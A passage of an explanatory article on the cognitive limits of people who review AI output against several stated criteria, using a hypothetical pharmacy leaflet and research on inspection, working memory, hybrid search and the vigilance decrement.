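# Human vigilance and cognitive load in reviewing AI outputs against multiple stated criteria

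## What does checking an AI's output against a list of criteria require of a person?

Reviewing AI output against stated criteria is a kind of inspection. A person examines something an AI system has produced, such as a report or a batch of suggested edits, for violations, which are places where it fails a requirement on a written list (the stated criteria). A comparison is one check of one output, or one suggested change, against one criterion.

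People do a lot of this work now, partly because the law requires it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define as monitoring what a system does and intervening when "professional judgment, established criteria, or legal provisions" call for it. Ordinary users also see guidelines and on-screen notices with instructions to "review" and "double-check" AI output, but they get almost none of the means to do it, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. In software, Garousi (2026), in *Human Oversight and Overload*, describes engineers spending less effort on building and more on assessing and comparing, though the evidence is thin because it comes from only eight sources, seven of them from practitioners.

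Mitchell and colleagues note that long text and code often have no single right answer to compare them with. A written list of criteria at least gives the reviewer something specific to check, but it also multiplies the work, because each criterion applies to each piece of the output.

### A leaflet, forty edits and eight criteria

Suppose a hospital pharmacy asks an AI to improve a leaflet for patients who are starting a blood-thinning medicine. The AI suggests 40 edits. A pharmacist must accept or reject each one, and the leaflet has to meet eight stated criteria:

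1. Doses and times match the approved text.
2. Every warning in the approved text survives.
3. No new medical advice appears.
4. No sentence runs past 20 words.
5. The medicine goes by one name throughout.
6. The leaflet addresses the reader as "you".
7. A reader without medical training can follow the wording.
8. The whole leaflet stays within 1,200 words.

This leaflet is hypothetical, but the situation is ordinary. In *Improving the Understandability of Clinical Guidelines*, Jones and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, to rewrite 20 guidelines from the UK health service's Injectable Medicines Guide. Pharmacists then reviewed the rewritten versions.

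Edit 17, for example, changes "Take one tablet every 12 hours" to "Take one tablet twice a day, with food". To check it against criterion 1, the pharmacist has to recall or reread the criterion, find the words about dose and time and the matching line of the approved text, compare them, and decide whether "twice a day" is close enough to "every 12 hours". The pharmacist then has to remember that edit 17 has been checked against criterion 1 but not the other seven. This matters because "with food" is new advice, which breaks criterion 3, and someone thinking about doses can read those two words without flagging them.

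Checking an AI's output against criteria has much the same structure as inspecting an aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996), a study of airline inspectors, describes four stages of inspection: search the item, detect that something differs from the ideal, judge whether the difference counts as a fault under the standard, and accept or reject the item. A list of criteria adds two tasks, finding the right criterion at the start and keeping track of progress through the list at the end. Both use working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep active and use at one moment, which limits how many criteria anyone can apply at once.

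It is easy to underrate the work of keeping track of what has been checked. In *Managing Verification Debt*, a commentary on AI in research, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) argue that even experienced researchers lose track of which statements came from evidence and which the AI merely suggested. They use "verification debt" to mean checking that people put off while they build on the unchecked work. That work may still be correct. In the leaflet, though, an edit that nobody has compared with criterion 2 looks the same on the page as one that has passed.

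### What the numbers add up to

A person who checks forty edits against eight criteria makes 320 comparisons. At ten seconds each, that takes about 53 minutes without a pause, while an AI can generate the edits in moments.

Now suppose four of the 320 comparisons involve a violation, and the pharmacist makes 60% of the comparisons and recognises 90% of the violations examined. The chance of catching any one violation is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so the pharmacist finds about two of the four on average. If detections are independent, the chance of finding all four is 0.54⁴, or about 8.5%.

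Most of that loss comes from skipped comparisons. A pharmacist who made only 60% of the comparisons but recognised every violation they examined would find all four violations 13% of the time, compared with 66% for one who made every comparison at the original 90% recognition rate.

Assuming independence can overstate or understate how well a reviewer does, depending on how people skip criteria. If all four violations fall under criterion 2, and the pharmacist either checks that criterion throughout or forgets it altogether, then with the same 60% and 90% the chance of finding all four rises to 39%. The chance of finding none also rises, from about 4% to 40%. The average stays at about two, but each review is now either fairly good or worthless, and the pharmacist may not know which.

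The 60% and 90% are illustrative, but the FAA team measured both rates when it filmed 12 experienced inspectors looking for cracks under rivet heads. When an inspector paused and moved the flashlight or his head for another look, the researchers assumed he had found something and was judging it. The 11 inspectors with usable video each located only 44% to 69% of the visible cracks. Their accuracy in judging what they located varied far more. One inspector located 48% of the cracks and judged all of those correctly, so he detected 48% overall. Another located 49% but recognised fewer than half of those, so he detected 20% overall.

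The percentages don't transfer to reviewing text, because inspecting rivets is a different task and, according to the FAA report, many of these cracks were smaller than airlines expect anyone to see. But the chance of catching a violation is still the chance of examining it multiplied by the chance of recognising it. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (See, Drury and colleagues, 2017) also treats search and decision as the two hardest steps in inspection, and puts typical error rates at 20% to 30% for anything beyond the simplest accept-or-reject task. By that standard, a reviewer who recognises 90% of the violations they examine is doing well.

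### Criteria differ in where the evidence sits

Ten seconds is a reasonable time to allow when the violation is visible in the text. The pharmacist can see from the edit alone that a 35-word sentence breaks criterion 4 and that "the patient should" breaks criterion 6.

Omissions are harder to catch. A smooth new sentence gives no sign that the old one carried a warning about bleeding, so the pharmacist has to go back to the approved text to see what is missing. *For the record* (2026), a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, states that omissions may be particularly difficult to identify because the reader must recognise what is absent. They are also common. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* (2026) cites an evaluation by Grolleau and colleagues of 100 clinical summaries from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which physicians counted 2 hallucinations and 25 omissions.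 In the GPT-4 guideline study, according to the commentary *Beyond GPT-4*, at least one pharmacist reported omissions in 30 of 153 subsections, compared with additions in 7 and changes of meaning in 18. If the 40 comparisons for criterion 2 take 30 seconds each instead of 10, the leaflet session grows from 53 minutes to 67.

Criteria can also conflict. Jones and colleagues remark that gains in readability often come with lost content, which is unsurprising because cutting a difficult idea makes a text easier to read. An edit that does well on readability (criterion 7) therefore deserves a closer check for lost content (criterion 2).

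Criterion 7 is also vague. Two careful pharmacists can agree on every fact about a sentence and disagree about whether a layperson could follow it. One remedy is to replace the vague wording with something measurable. The PMCPA, which administers the British drug industry's code of practice, does this for the requirement that prescribing information be clear and legible. In *What is meant by 'a clear and legible manner which assists readability'?*, it recommends a lower-case "x" at least 1 mm high and lines of no more than 100 characters. But it also recommends "sufficient" space between lines and "adequate" contrast, so the reader still has to make some judgements.

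The usual proxy for plain wording is a school-grade reading score. *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials* (2026), a review of 31 studies, mostly of models that are now old, found that the models improved readability but often missed the required grade. A good score also doesn't show that a text is accurate. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve the Readability* (2026) reports that AI rewriting made German medical texts easier by two to three school grades on average, but that some of the rewritten texts contained incorrect information.

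Criterion 8 is different again, because it is cumulative. Say the leaflet starts at 1,150 words and each of the 40 edits adds two. Any one edit would bring it to 1,152 words, well within the limit, but all 40 bring it to 1,230, which is over. A pharmacist could check all 40 edits against criterion 8 correctly, one at a time, and still approve a leaflet that breaks it. A single word count at the end is a better check, though it leaves the pharmacist with an awkward choice about which harmless edits to give up. Gaube and colleagues mention the same difficulty in AI oversight generally, where some signs of trouble emerge only in aggregate.

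### Hits, misses and false alarms

Flagging a real violation is a hit, and passing it as acceptable is a miss. Flagging an acceptable edit is a false alarm. Grading reviewers fairly means counting false alarms as well as hits, because a pharmacist who rejects all 40 edits catches every violation without separating the violations from the acceptable edits.

Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on the senses, deals with this by splitting performance in two. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a person can tell violations from acceptable edits. The response threshold is how much evidence the person needs before reporting one. (Most papers call the threshold the "criterion", which has nothing to do with the stated criteria on a list.) Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied the theory to people looking for inaccurate and unfair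 AI outputs. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, use it to score job candidates who check AI-assisted work, with these formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

threshold = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a distance along a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Imagine three reviewers who each check 100 edits that violate criterion 1 and 100 that meet it:

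| Reviewer | Hits (of 100) | False alarms (of 100) | Sensitivity (d′) | Response threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 16 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| B | 50 | 2 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| C | 84 | 50 | 1.0 | −0.5 |

A and B are about equally good at telling right doses from wrong ones, but B catches far fewer errors because B objects only when nearly certain. C catches as many errors as A but also objects to half of the acceptable edits. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out more generally in *Beyond detection rate* that a fall in detections can come from lower sensitivity or a higher threshold for objecting, and that the two can't be distinguished if false alarms were already close to zero.

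On the FAA rivet panels, one inspector found 73 of 117 cracks and another found 69, but the first made 40 false calls out of a possible 382 and the second made 2. Studies of AI-assisted decisions can hide this kind of difference. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that they usually report accuracy and agreement with the AI, which don't show whether the system's design has changed people's decision thresholds.

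A high threshold is sometimes right. The best setting depends on how rare violations are and how much harm each kind of error does. In the leaflet, 316 comparisons are clean and four are not, a ratio of 79 to 1. If both kinds of error mattered equally, the pharmacist should, by Peh and colleagues' formula, object only when the evidence is at least 79 times more likely under a violation than under an acceptable edit. But the errors don't matter equally with a blood thinner, and the more a missed violation could hurt a patient, the lower the threshold should be.

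One leaflet contains far too few violations to measure a reviewer's sensitivity. A reviewer who catches all four has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. The standard correction adds half a hit and divides by five instead of four, which gives 90%. Missing one violation lowers the corrected rate to 70%. Peh and colleagues therefore recommend estimating sensitivity across several tasks.

All of this assumes that someone knows the right answers. *Beyond GPT-4* notes that when three pharmacists reviewed the GPT-4 guidelines, all three reported an omission in only 8 subsections, and a single reviewer raised 65% of all the issues. The others may have overlooked those problems or thought them too minor to report, but counts of agreement can't show which.

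### Three failures behind a miss

Suppose the finished leaflet is missing its warning about bleeding. The pharmacist may never have compared that edit with criterion 2, or may have compared it badly, glancing at the approved text and missing the gap. The pharmacist may also have seen the gap, but nobody restored the warning because the note went astray or because the pharmacist assumed that a colleague had approved the cut.

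The patient gets the same leaflet in each case, but the errors need very different fixes. Training people to recognise missing warnings doesn't help when they skip the comparison that would reveal one. For this reason, the FAA researchers filmed their inspectors, and they concluded that all of them needed help with searching but only a few needed help with deciding.

Signal detection measures are misleading when these failures aren't separated. Suppose a pharmacist catches 90% of violations and raises false alarms on 5% of acceptable edits in the comparisons actually made, giving a d′ of 2.9 and a threshold of 0.2. If the same pharmacist makes only 60% of the comparisons and an evaluator counts every unmade one as a pass, the rates become 54% and 3%, d′ falls to 2.0 and the threshold rises to 0.9. The pharmacist then appears less perceptive and more reluctant to flag violations, even though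 their judgement hasn't changed.

Failing to act gets less attention than the other two, and the leaflet calculation has not yet included it. If the reviewer fails to act on one in ten recognised violations, the chance of catching and fixing all four drops from 8.5% to 5.6%. Gaube and colleagues treat intervention as a separate process from monitoring, one that requires the person to have the authority, skill and willingness to step in, and a workable action that is not too burdensome. A pharmacist who can only accept or reject the 40 edits as a batch, with the printer waiting, may notice the missing warning and still accept them.

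## How many criteria can a person hold in mind and compare at once?

People can keep about four things in mind, according to research that came after the popular rule of thumb of about seven. The pharmacist can still apply all eight criteria to every edit by taking them one at a time and looking back at the list. Working memory becomes a limit when someone tries to apply several criteria in a single reading, or when one criterion depends on several facts at once.

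### Where seven and four come from

Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven*, described two limits that happen to fall near seven. The limit on judgement is that people can reliably sort things that differ in only one respect, such as tones that differ only in pitch, into about seven categories. The limit on memory is that people can repeat back about seven items they have just heard, although the number ranges from about nine for binary digits to about five for short English words. Miller called it "a fundamental mistake" to treat the two limits as one.

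A less famous part of the paper is more relevant to reviewing. In one experiment, listeners rated tones on six attributes at once, each with five possible values. They took in more information overall than listeners who judged a single attribute, but they judged each attribute less accurately. Miller also describes an older experiment in which Chapman briefly showed people displays that varied in three attributes. People told beforehand which attribute to report were more accurate than people told afterwards, who had to judge all three. A pharmacist who reads an edit with eight criteria in mind is in much the same position as the second group, except that the pharmacist can reread the edit.

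The lower figure comes from *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, in which Cowan (2001) reviewed a wide range of experiments and concluded that people can hold three to five chunks, or about four on average. A chunk is a set of items strongly associated with one another and much more weakly associated with whatever else the person has in mind. The letters "fbicbsibmirs" are twelve items to most people, but only four chunks to someone who spots FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS. People can seem to hold more than four chunks if they silently rehearse the items or combine them into bigger chunks, so Cowan relied on experiments that prevent both, for example by making people keep repeating a word.

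Those restrictions make it hard to infer a limit of four criteria from a limit of four chunks. Cowan excluded experiments in which the items stay in view, because people can look again and refill their memory. A pharmacist with a printed list can do this, so four may be too low for a reviewer. Cowan also excluded experiments in which people have to store information while working on it, because the work uses some of the same capacity. The pharmacist has to do this too, so four may instead be too high.

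Psychologists also disagree about Cowan's figure. Some think that time limits short-term memory more than the number of items does, and others think that each kind of material has its own limit. In *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026) showed people 12 items, three of each kind named in the title, and asked them to recall all 12 in order. People recalled about 4.6 on average. They did better when items of the same kind appeared together than when the order was scrambled, and better still when a pause separated the groups. Being of the same kind didn't help much when the items were scattered.

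That study suggests that a reviewer who has to keep several criteria in mind should check related ones together, although its items were all visual, so it doesn't show how people remember rules. In the leaflet, the reviewer needs the approved text to check criteria 1 to 3 (doses, warnings and new advice), while criteria 4 to 6 (sentence length, the medicine's name and "you") concern only the new wording.

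A memory aid might help too, but it takes practice. Miller describes an experiment by Sidney Smith, who taught people to remember binary digits in groups by giving each group a new name. After five or ten minutes of study they could all remember more digits, but fewer than Smith and Miller had expected. Miller's explanation was that unless translating digits into names is nearly automatic, people lose the next group while still working on the last one. An acronym for eight criteria could cause the same problem if the reviewer has to work out what each letter stands for.

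### When one criterion depends on several facts

In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) measured how many variables people can relate to one another in a single decision by asking them to interpret graphs of statistical interactions. In a two-way interaction, the effect of one variable depends on another, as when a medicine raises the risk of bleeding more in older patients than in younger ones. In a three-way interaction, a third variable changes how the first two interact, as when that difference between older and younger patients depends on whether they also take aspirin.

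People were slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and they did no better than chance with five-way interactions. The researchers concluded that a person can process about four related variables at most. They chose interactions because these are hard to break into smaller problems.

Most lists of criteria can easily be split into separate checks. Whether a sentence runs past 20 words doesn't depend on whether it calls the reader "you", so a reviewer with eight criteria doesn't have to work through an eight-way interaction. But a single criterion can involve several interacting variables. If the right dose depends on some combination of the patient's age, weight, kidney function and other medicines, checking one line of the leaflet against criterion 1 could already reach the limit of what a person can compare at once.

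In a University of Queensland announcement (2005), Halford warned that an overloaded worker may fall back on a simpler version of the task that leaves some aspects out. The warning was about workplaces and was not a result of the experiment. If the pharmacist does this, they can honestly tick off the comparison after checking the dose against a simpler criterion than the one on the list, so the miss is easy to overlook. The announcement also reports that people's confidence fell along with their performance as the problems became more complex, so they may have sensed that they were struggling. A reviewer who feels that way could write the facts in a small table and work through them in steps.

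### Searching for a hundred targets

Experiments on "hybrid search" seem to contradict all this. In hybrid search, a person looks through a display for any of several targets held in memory, as a shopper scans a shelf for anything on a memorised list. In *Saved by a Log*, Wolfe (2012) had people memorise 1 to 100 pictures of objects, then look for any of them in displays of 1 to 16 objects. They could do it even with 100 targets, far more than working memory can hold.

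Search time rose in a straight line with the number of objects on display, but only with the logarithm of the number of targets in memory. The pattern is roughly

search time = a + V × (b + c × log₂ M)

where V is the number of objects on display, M is the number of memorised targets, and a, b and c are constants that researchers estimate from the data. With a fixed display, each doubling of the target list adds the same amount of time. Going from 1 target to 16 takes four doublings, and going from 16 to 100 takes only about 2.6 more. Wolfe used results for 1 to 16 targets to predict how long a different set of people would take with 100, and the predictions were accurate. If people compared every face in a crowd of 100 with every one of 1,000 friends, at 25 milliseconds a time, they would need more than 40 minutes to establish that no friend was there.

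The result also holds for words. Boettcher and Wolfe (2015), in *Searching for the right word*, repeated the experiment with ten people who memorised up to 16 words and looked for them among other words. The researchers used the results for shorter lists to predict the search time for 16 targets in a 16-word display. The logarithmic prediction was off by 131 milliseconds and the straight-line prediction by 691. People took about 3.5 seconds to find a target under those conditions, compared with 2.7 seconds in the equivalent experiment with pictures, and made errors only 2% of the time.

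In a second experiment, 12 people looked for words from phrases they already knew by heart, one of which was 86 words long. The pattern was again logarithmic, and people found words from the beginning or end of a phrase no faster than words from the middle.

One explanation, which Boettcher and Wolfe take from work by Leite and Ratcliff, is that the mind gathers evidence for all the memorised targets in parallel and recognises a target when the evidence for it reaches a threshold. With more targets, random noise is more likely to push the evidence for one of them over the threshold and cause a false alarm. People can prevent this by requiring more evidence before they respond, which takes longer. The increase needed to keep errors steady makes search time grow with the logarithm of the number of targets. Longer lists may still reduce accuracy somewhat. Drew, Boettcher and Wolfe (2017) describe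 slightly higher error rates in Wolfe's experiment as the number of targets grew.

### Does hybrid search help a reviewer?

It helps with criteria that a reviewer can turn into a list of things to spot. For criterion 5, the pharmacist could memorise the medicine's brand names and abbreviations and look for them while reading, with "the patient" and "patients should" added to the same list for criterion 6. But a computer can search for fixed phrases faster and more reliably, so these comparisons least need a person.

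The other criteria are harder to handle this way because they are rules. The pharmacist can recognise a memorised word on sight, but has to look at the approved text to know whether "one tablet twice a day" is right. If a warning has been deleted, there is no wording to recognise.

Searching for categories is a little closer to applying a rule. *Examining the effects of passive and active strategies on behavior* (Madrid and Hout, 2019) describes an experiment by Cunningham and Wolfe in which people memorised up to eight categories and looked for any member of them. This was harder than looking for specific pictures, but search time still followed the logarithmic pattern. However, people searching for animals can recognise a dog by sight, while a pharmacist checking whether medical advice is new also has to know what the old advice was.

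The low error rate in the word experiment should also be interpreted with caution, because every display contained a target and people had to click on it. They could click on the wrong word, but they couldn't decide that a display had no target and move on. A reviewer misses a violation by wrongly deciding that an edit is clean, and most of the leaflet's edits are clean.

Participants in these experiments also learn their targets thoroughly. *You look familiar, but I don't care* (Wolfe, Boettcher and colleagues, 2015) notes that the logarithmic result came from experiments that kept the same targets for a whole block of trials. In *Order, please!* (Wiegand, Westenberg and Wolfe, 2021), which used a typical procedure, people had to score at least 90% on a memory test twice in a row before they could start searching. Few reviewers have to pass a test on the criteria before they start reviewing.

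Barbosa, Ruarte and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the effects of context, visual working memory, and inhibitory control*, removed both advantages. Their 110 online participants saw a new set of one to eight target pictures before every search, and half the searches contained no target. Search time still grew logarithmically, but accuracy fell from 97% with one target to 58% with eight. Overall, people detected 67% of the targets and raised false alarms on 26% of the displays without one, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1, close to reviewer C's in the table above.

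The study had no comparison group with a fixed list, so it can't show how much of the drop came from changing the targets. It also used only images. But Barbosa and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people responded faster and made fewer errors with fixed lists than with changing ones. Performance was worst when a target in one search could become a distractor in the next. A pharmacist who moves between documents with different house rules faces something similar, since "the patient" may be a violation in a leaflet but correct in a guideline for doctors. Reviewing all the documents that share a list before moving to the next list would keep the targets stable for longer.

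Madrid and Hout also tested whether people search better when they relax. They told some participants to let the targets "pop out" and others to direct their attention actively around the display. The relaxed group was much faster and slightly less accurate, and it scored better on a combined measure of the two. Giving up some accuracy for speed makes sense when looking for cereal, but not when checking a leaflet about a blood thinner.

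### More kinds of fault to look for

Even two kinds of target can be harder to find together than separately. *Costs in Searching for Two Targets* (Menneer et al., 2007) compared one search for two kinds of target with two separate searches for one kind each. People did worse in the combined search, an effect called the dual-target cost. Menneer and colleagues later found that the effect was smaller when the two targets shared a colour, probably because people could use that colour to decide where to look. These experiments used images, and the researchers suggested that airport screeners might do better if each looked for fewer types of threat.

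The finding is compatible with hybrid search. Under Wolfe's logarithmic relationship, extra targets still slow the search, but each one adds less time than the one before. It is also harder to guide the eyes towards either of two targets when they look very different.

Industrial inspection shows a similar effect. In *Task Complexity in Visual Inspection*, Gallwey and Drury (1986) varied the number of fault types that people had to look for in a simulated inspection task, and found that performance fell as the number rose. This is closer to reviewing against criteria, because an inspector has to find a possible fault and then decide whether it counts as one. But the task was still visual, so we can infer little from the size of the drop about how much harder it is to review against eight written criteria than four.

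The best evidence from text comes from code review, in which programmers check one another's changes to software. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) measured the working memory of 50 people, most of them professional developers, and asked them to review code changes to which the researchers had added defects. People with greater capacity tended to find more "delocalised" defects, which a reviewer can recognise only by connecting pieces of code in different places. Working memory made almost no difference for other defects.

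The study shows an association, and something else about the people with greater capacity may explain it. The pattern makes sense, though, because a reviewer can spot a 35-word sentence without remembering the rest of the leaflet, but has to remember or reread edit 4 to notice that edit 31 calls the medicine by a different name. Baum and colleagues also found that people reviewed small changes more effectively than large ones, which is a reason to ask an AI for its edits in smaller batches.

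Reviewers can also reduce the load by making several passes through the document, each with fewer criteria. The pharmacist could check all 40 edits against criterion 1, then all 40 against criterion 2, and so on. This still takes 320 comparisons, but the pharmacist needs to keep only one criterion in mind at a time, like the people in Chapman's experiment who knew what they would have to report.

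Separate passes take longer because the pharmacist has to reread each edit. If each extra reading takes five seconds, eight passes add about 23 minutes to the original 53. A compromise is one pass for criteria 1 to 3 with the approved text alongside, one for criteria 4 to 6, one for readability, and a word count at the end. That adds only about seven minutes. The first two passes each require holding three criteria in mind at once, but those criteria are related. A written list also saves the pharmacist from recalling the criteria, although the pharmacist may not use it. Passes with fewer criteria may also be easier to sustain over a long session.

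### After the first violation

Finding one violation can make the next one harder to find. Radiologists noticed this in their own work and called it "satisfaction of search", on the theory that someone who finds one abnormality feels satisfied and stops looking. Researchers now tend to call these errors subsequent search misses, because stopping early is only one possible cause. A person may also keep looking for more of what they just found, or have less working memory because they are still holding the first target in mind.

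The effect can also occur in people who aren't doctors. Fleck, Samei and Mitroff (2010), in *Generalized "Satisfaction of Search"*, had people with no training in radiology look for T shapes among L shapes. Under some conditions, they were more likely to miss a faint T when the display also contained an obvious one. Comparing the same kind of faint target with and without an obvious one is important because people usually find the easiest target first, so the remaining targets are harder on average even if finding the first has no effect.

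In *Memory for Found Targets Interferes With Subsequent Performance in Multiple-Target Search*, Cain and Mitroff (2013) changed the display after people found a target. People found more of the remaining targets if the first one disappeared or turned a distinctive colour, but not if it was replaced with an ordinary distractor. The researchers concluded that the main burden was remembering the found target, because people still have to keep track of one that has turned into a distractor but have little to remember if it has vanished or stands out by its colour.

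All of these experiments used images, and the effect may be larger or smaller in text. Suppose a pharmacist notices an obvious violation in an edit 90% of the time, and a subtle one 60% of the time when it is the only problem. If an edit contains both, and finding one doesn't affect the chance of finding the other, the pharmacist will find both 54% of the time. If finding the obvious one cuts the chance of finding the subtle one to 45%, the pharmacist will find both about 41% of the time.

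How much this matters depends on what the pharmacist does next. Edit 17 changed "every 12 hours" to "twice a day, with food". If the pharmacist rejects the whole edit because "twice a day" breaks criterion 1, "with food" is removed too, and missing it does no harm. But if the pharmacist corrects only the timing, the unapproved advice about food stays in the leaflet, in a sentence that now looks checked. Highlighting the first violation and finishing the other comparisons before fixing anything would make that less likely, and would be similar to the colour change that helped in Cain and Mitroff's experiment.

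## Why does checking get worse as a session goes on?

People who watch for occasional targets detect fewer of them as time passes, and most of the loss comes within the first half hour. Checking the leaflet takes 53 minutes at ten seconds per comparison, so the pharmacist would do much of the work after that point. But nearly all the evidence comes from experiments in which brief signals arrive at a pace set by a machine. The limited evidence on people who set their own pace suggests that the decline is smaller or depends on the kind of violation.

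### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the British Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he devised. For two hours, people watched a hand move round a blank clock face in regular steps and reported the occasional double jump.

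*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies Press chapter, reports that detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Researchers have since found a similar decline, called the vigilance decrement, in many other tasks. It usually ends within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. These figures are group averages, though, and Hemmerich and colleagues note that individuals rarely decline so smoothly.

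Mackworth also found that a half-hour break, a telephone call, or feedback on how well people were doing could reduce or eliminate the decline, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect (Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*). An on-screen notice telling people to double-check an AI's work is also a way of urging them to pay attention.

A decline of this size would only slightly reduce the number of violations found in the leaflet review. Suppose the pharmacist recognises 90% of the violations examined in the first half of the session and 80% in the second, with two of the leaflet's four violations in each half. If the pharmacist makes 60% of the comparisons throughout, the average number of violations found drops from 2.16 to 2.04, or one extra miss in about eight leaflets. Skipped comparisons account for about 1.4 missed violations in every leaflet. The decline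 would matter more if people also skipped more comparisons as the session went on.

### Do people notice less, or report less?

The fall in detections could come from lower sensitivity or from a higher response threshold. An instruction to flag anything doubtful might help a reviewer whose threshold has risen, because they still have some sense that an edit looks wrong, but it would do little for a reviewer who can no longer tell good edits from bad ones.

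Psychologists have disagreed about this since 1963, when two teams applied signal detection theory to it. Broadbent and Gregory found that the threshold rose while sensitivity held steady, but Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. Klein and Feltmate report that by 1977 Swets, one of the theory's developers, had reviewed dozens of experiments and concluded that the threshold almost always rose. Sensitivity fell in only some of them, typically by about 20%.

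Lower sensitivity is hard to separate from a higher threshold because people in these experiments raise so few false alarms. Lower sensitivity would increase false alarms and a higher threshold would reduce them, but a rate already close to zero cannot fall much further.

Suppose a reviewer's sensitivity stays at 3.5 throughout a session while the threshold rises from 0.75 to 1.25. The hit rate falls from 84% to 69%, and the false-alarm rate falls from 0.6% to 0.1%. If each half of the session contains 100 acceptable edits, there is nearly an even chance that the reviewer raises no false alarms in either half. If that happens, an evaluator who applies the usual correction for zeros will calculate a sensitivity of 3.6 in the first half and 3.1 in the second. The reviewer will appear to have become less perceptive, even though they only became more reluctant to flag edits.

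Thomson, Besner and Smilek showed with real data in 2016 that an apparent fall in sensitivity can depend on which responses are counted. They asked people to respond whenever a word named a four-legged animal. The other words all named everyday objects for one group, but for a second group some named creatures without four legs, which produced more false alarms. Sensitivity seemed to fall in both groups when the researchers counted every response. When they compared only the four-legged animals with the creatures without four legs, the threshold for responding still rose but sensitivity did not fall.

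Thomson's team concluded that there was little basis for claiming a loss of sensitivity. Fraulini and colleagues (2017) defended the older view that sensitivity does fall in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings*. Klein and Feltmate agree with Fraulini and colleagues that Thomson's team ignored much of the earlier research. They accept that some reported losses of sensitivity are artefacts, but think it unwarranted to reject them all.

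A third possibility is that people sometimes stop paying attention altogether. Someone who looks away or daydreams reports nothing, so hits and false alarms both fall, which looks like a mix of lower sensitivity and a higher threshold. Researchers can separate the three explanations by varying how obvious the targets are, because an inattentive person misses even the obvious targets that a cautious person would report.

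*Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley and Yamani, 2021) used this method with 99 young adults and found evidence for all three causes. Later results have favoured two of them. *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again* (Inman, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a preregistered replication, attributed most of the decline to higher thresholds and lapses of attention. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley, Gyles and colleagues, 2026) also found no change in sensitivity, although people's tendency to guess changed.

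In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) had people judge whether each image in a stream appeared for a short or long time, so that a missing response revealed a lapse. Missing responses became more common, but they didn't account for the rise in the threshold, and sensitivity didn't change reliably.

The recent evidence therefore suggests that people mostly become more reluctant to report targets and drift off more often. For a reviewer, drifting off has the same result as skipping a comparison, because the pharmacist may look at edit 31 without comparing it with anything.

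### When the standard is in memory

Parasuraman argued in 1979 that sensitivity falls over time only when items come quickly and people must compare each one with a standard held in memory. This older finding seems to apply directly to checking against criteria. Researchers call tasks that rely on a remembered standard "successive", such as judging whether a line is longer than usual. In "simultaneous" tasks, such as judging whether two lines are the same length, everything needed for the decision is on display.

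Klein and Feltmate describe the experiments behind this claim. In one, people listened to 15 or 30 sounds a minute for 45 minutes. Some heard bursts of noise and listened for a tone hidden in some of the bursts. Others heard a series of tones and listened for one slightly louder than the rest, which meant remembering the usual loudness. Hits and false alarms fell in all four conditions, as they would if thresholds had risen. Sensitivity fell only for people who listened for louder tones at 30 sounds a minute. In a second experiment, with flashing lights, sensitivity again fell only when people had to remember the standard.

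Later research has mostly failed to support the distinction between checking from memory and checking with the reference material in view. If the distinction applied to reviewing, a pharmacist who had memorised the criteria would get worse at recognising violations over the session, while one who could see the list and the approved text would not.

In 1995, See and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 42 studies and 138 experimental conditions. They measured how far sensitivity fell between the first and last periods of each session, relative to the variability in the data. The table shows the averages, as reproduced by Klein and Feltmate. Larger numbers mean a bigger fall, and the number of conditions is in brackets.

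| Material | Pace | Everything on display | Standard in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sights and sounds | Slow | 0.91 (7) | 0.38 (15) |
| Sights and sounds | Fast | 0.74 (30) | 0.72 (45) |
| Letters, digits and other symbols | Slow | 0.00 (1) | 0.78 (3) |
| Letters, digits and other symbols | Fast | 0.47 (30) | 0.76 (5) |

Weighted by the number of conditions, the average fall is 0.65 with the standard in memory and 0.63 with everything on display. A more detailed analysis partly supported Parasuraman, because a faster pace made the fall steeper when people compared sights or sounds with a remembered standard. For symbols, which are closer to written text, the fall was larger with the standard in memory, but only eight conditions tested this combination. Many of these studies may also have had too few false alarms to measure sensitivity properly.

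*Examining the Role of Task Requirements* (Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues, 2018) reports a direct test in which 57 students watched pairs of coloured letters for 40 minutes. A new pair appeared every two seconds, and only 40 of the 1,200 pairs were targets. One group looked for pairs that differed in letter or colour, while the other had to remember a specific target, a red "p" with a blue "d". The researchers adjusted how long the letters stayed on screen to suit each person, because remembering a target can take extra time and earlier researchers might have mistaken slowness for inaccuracy.

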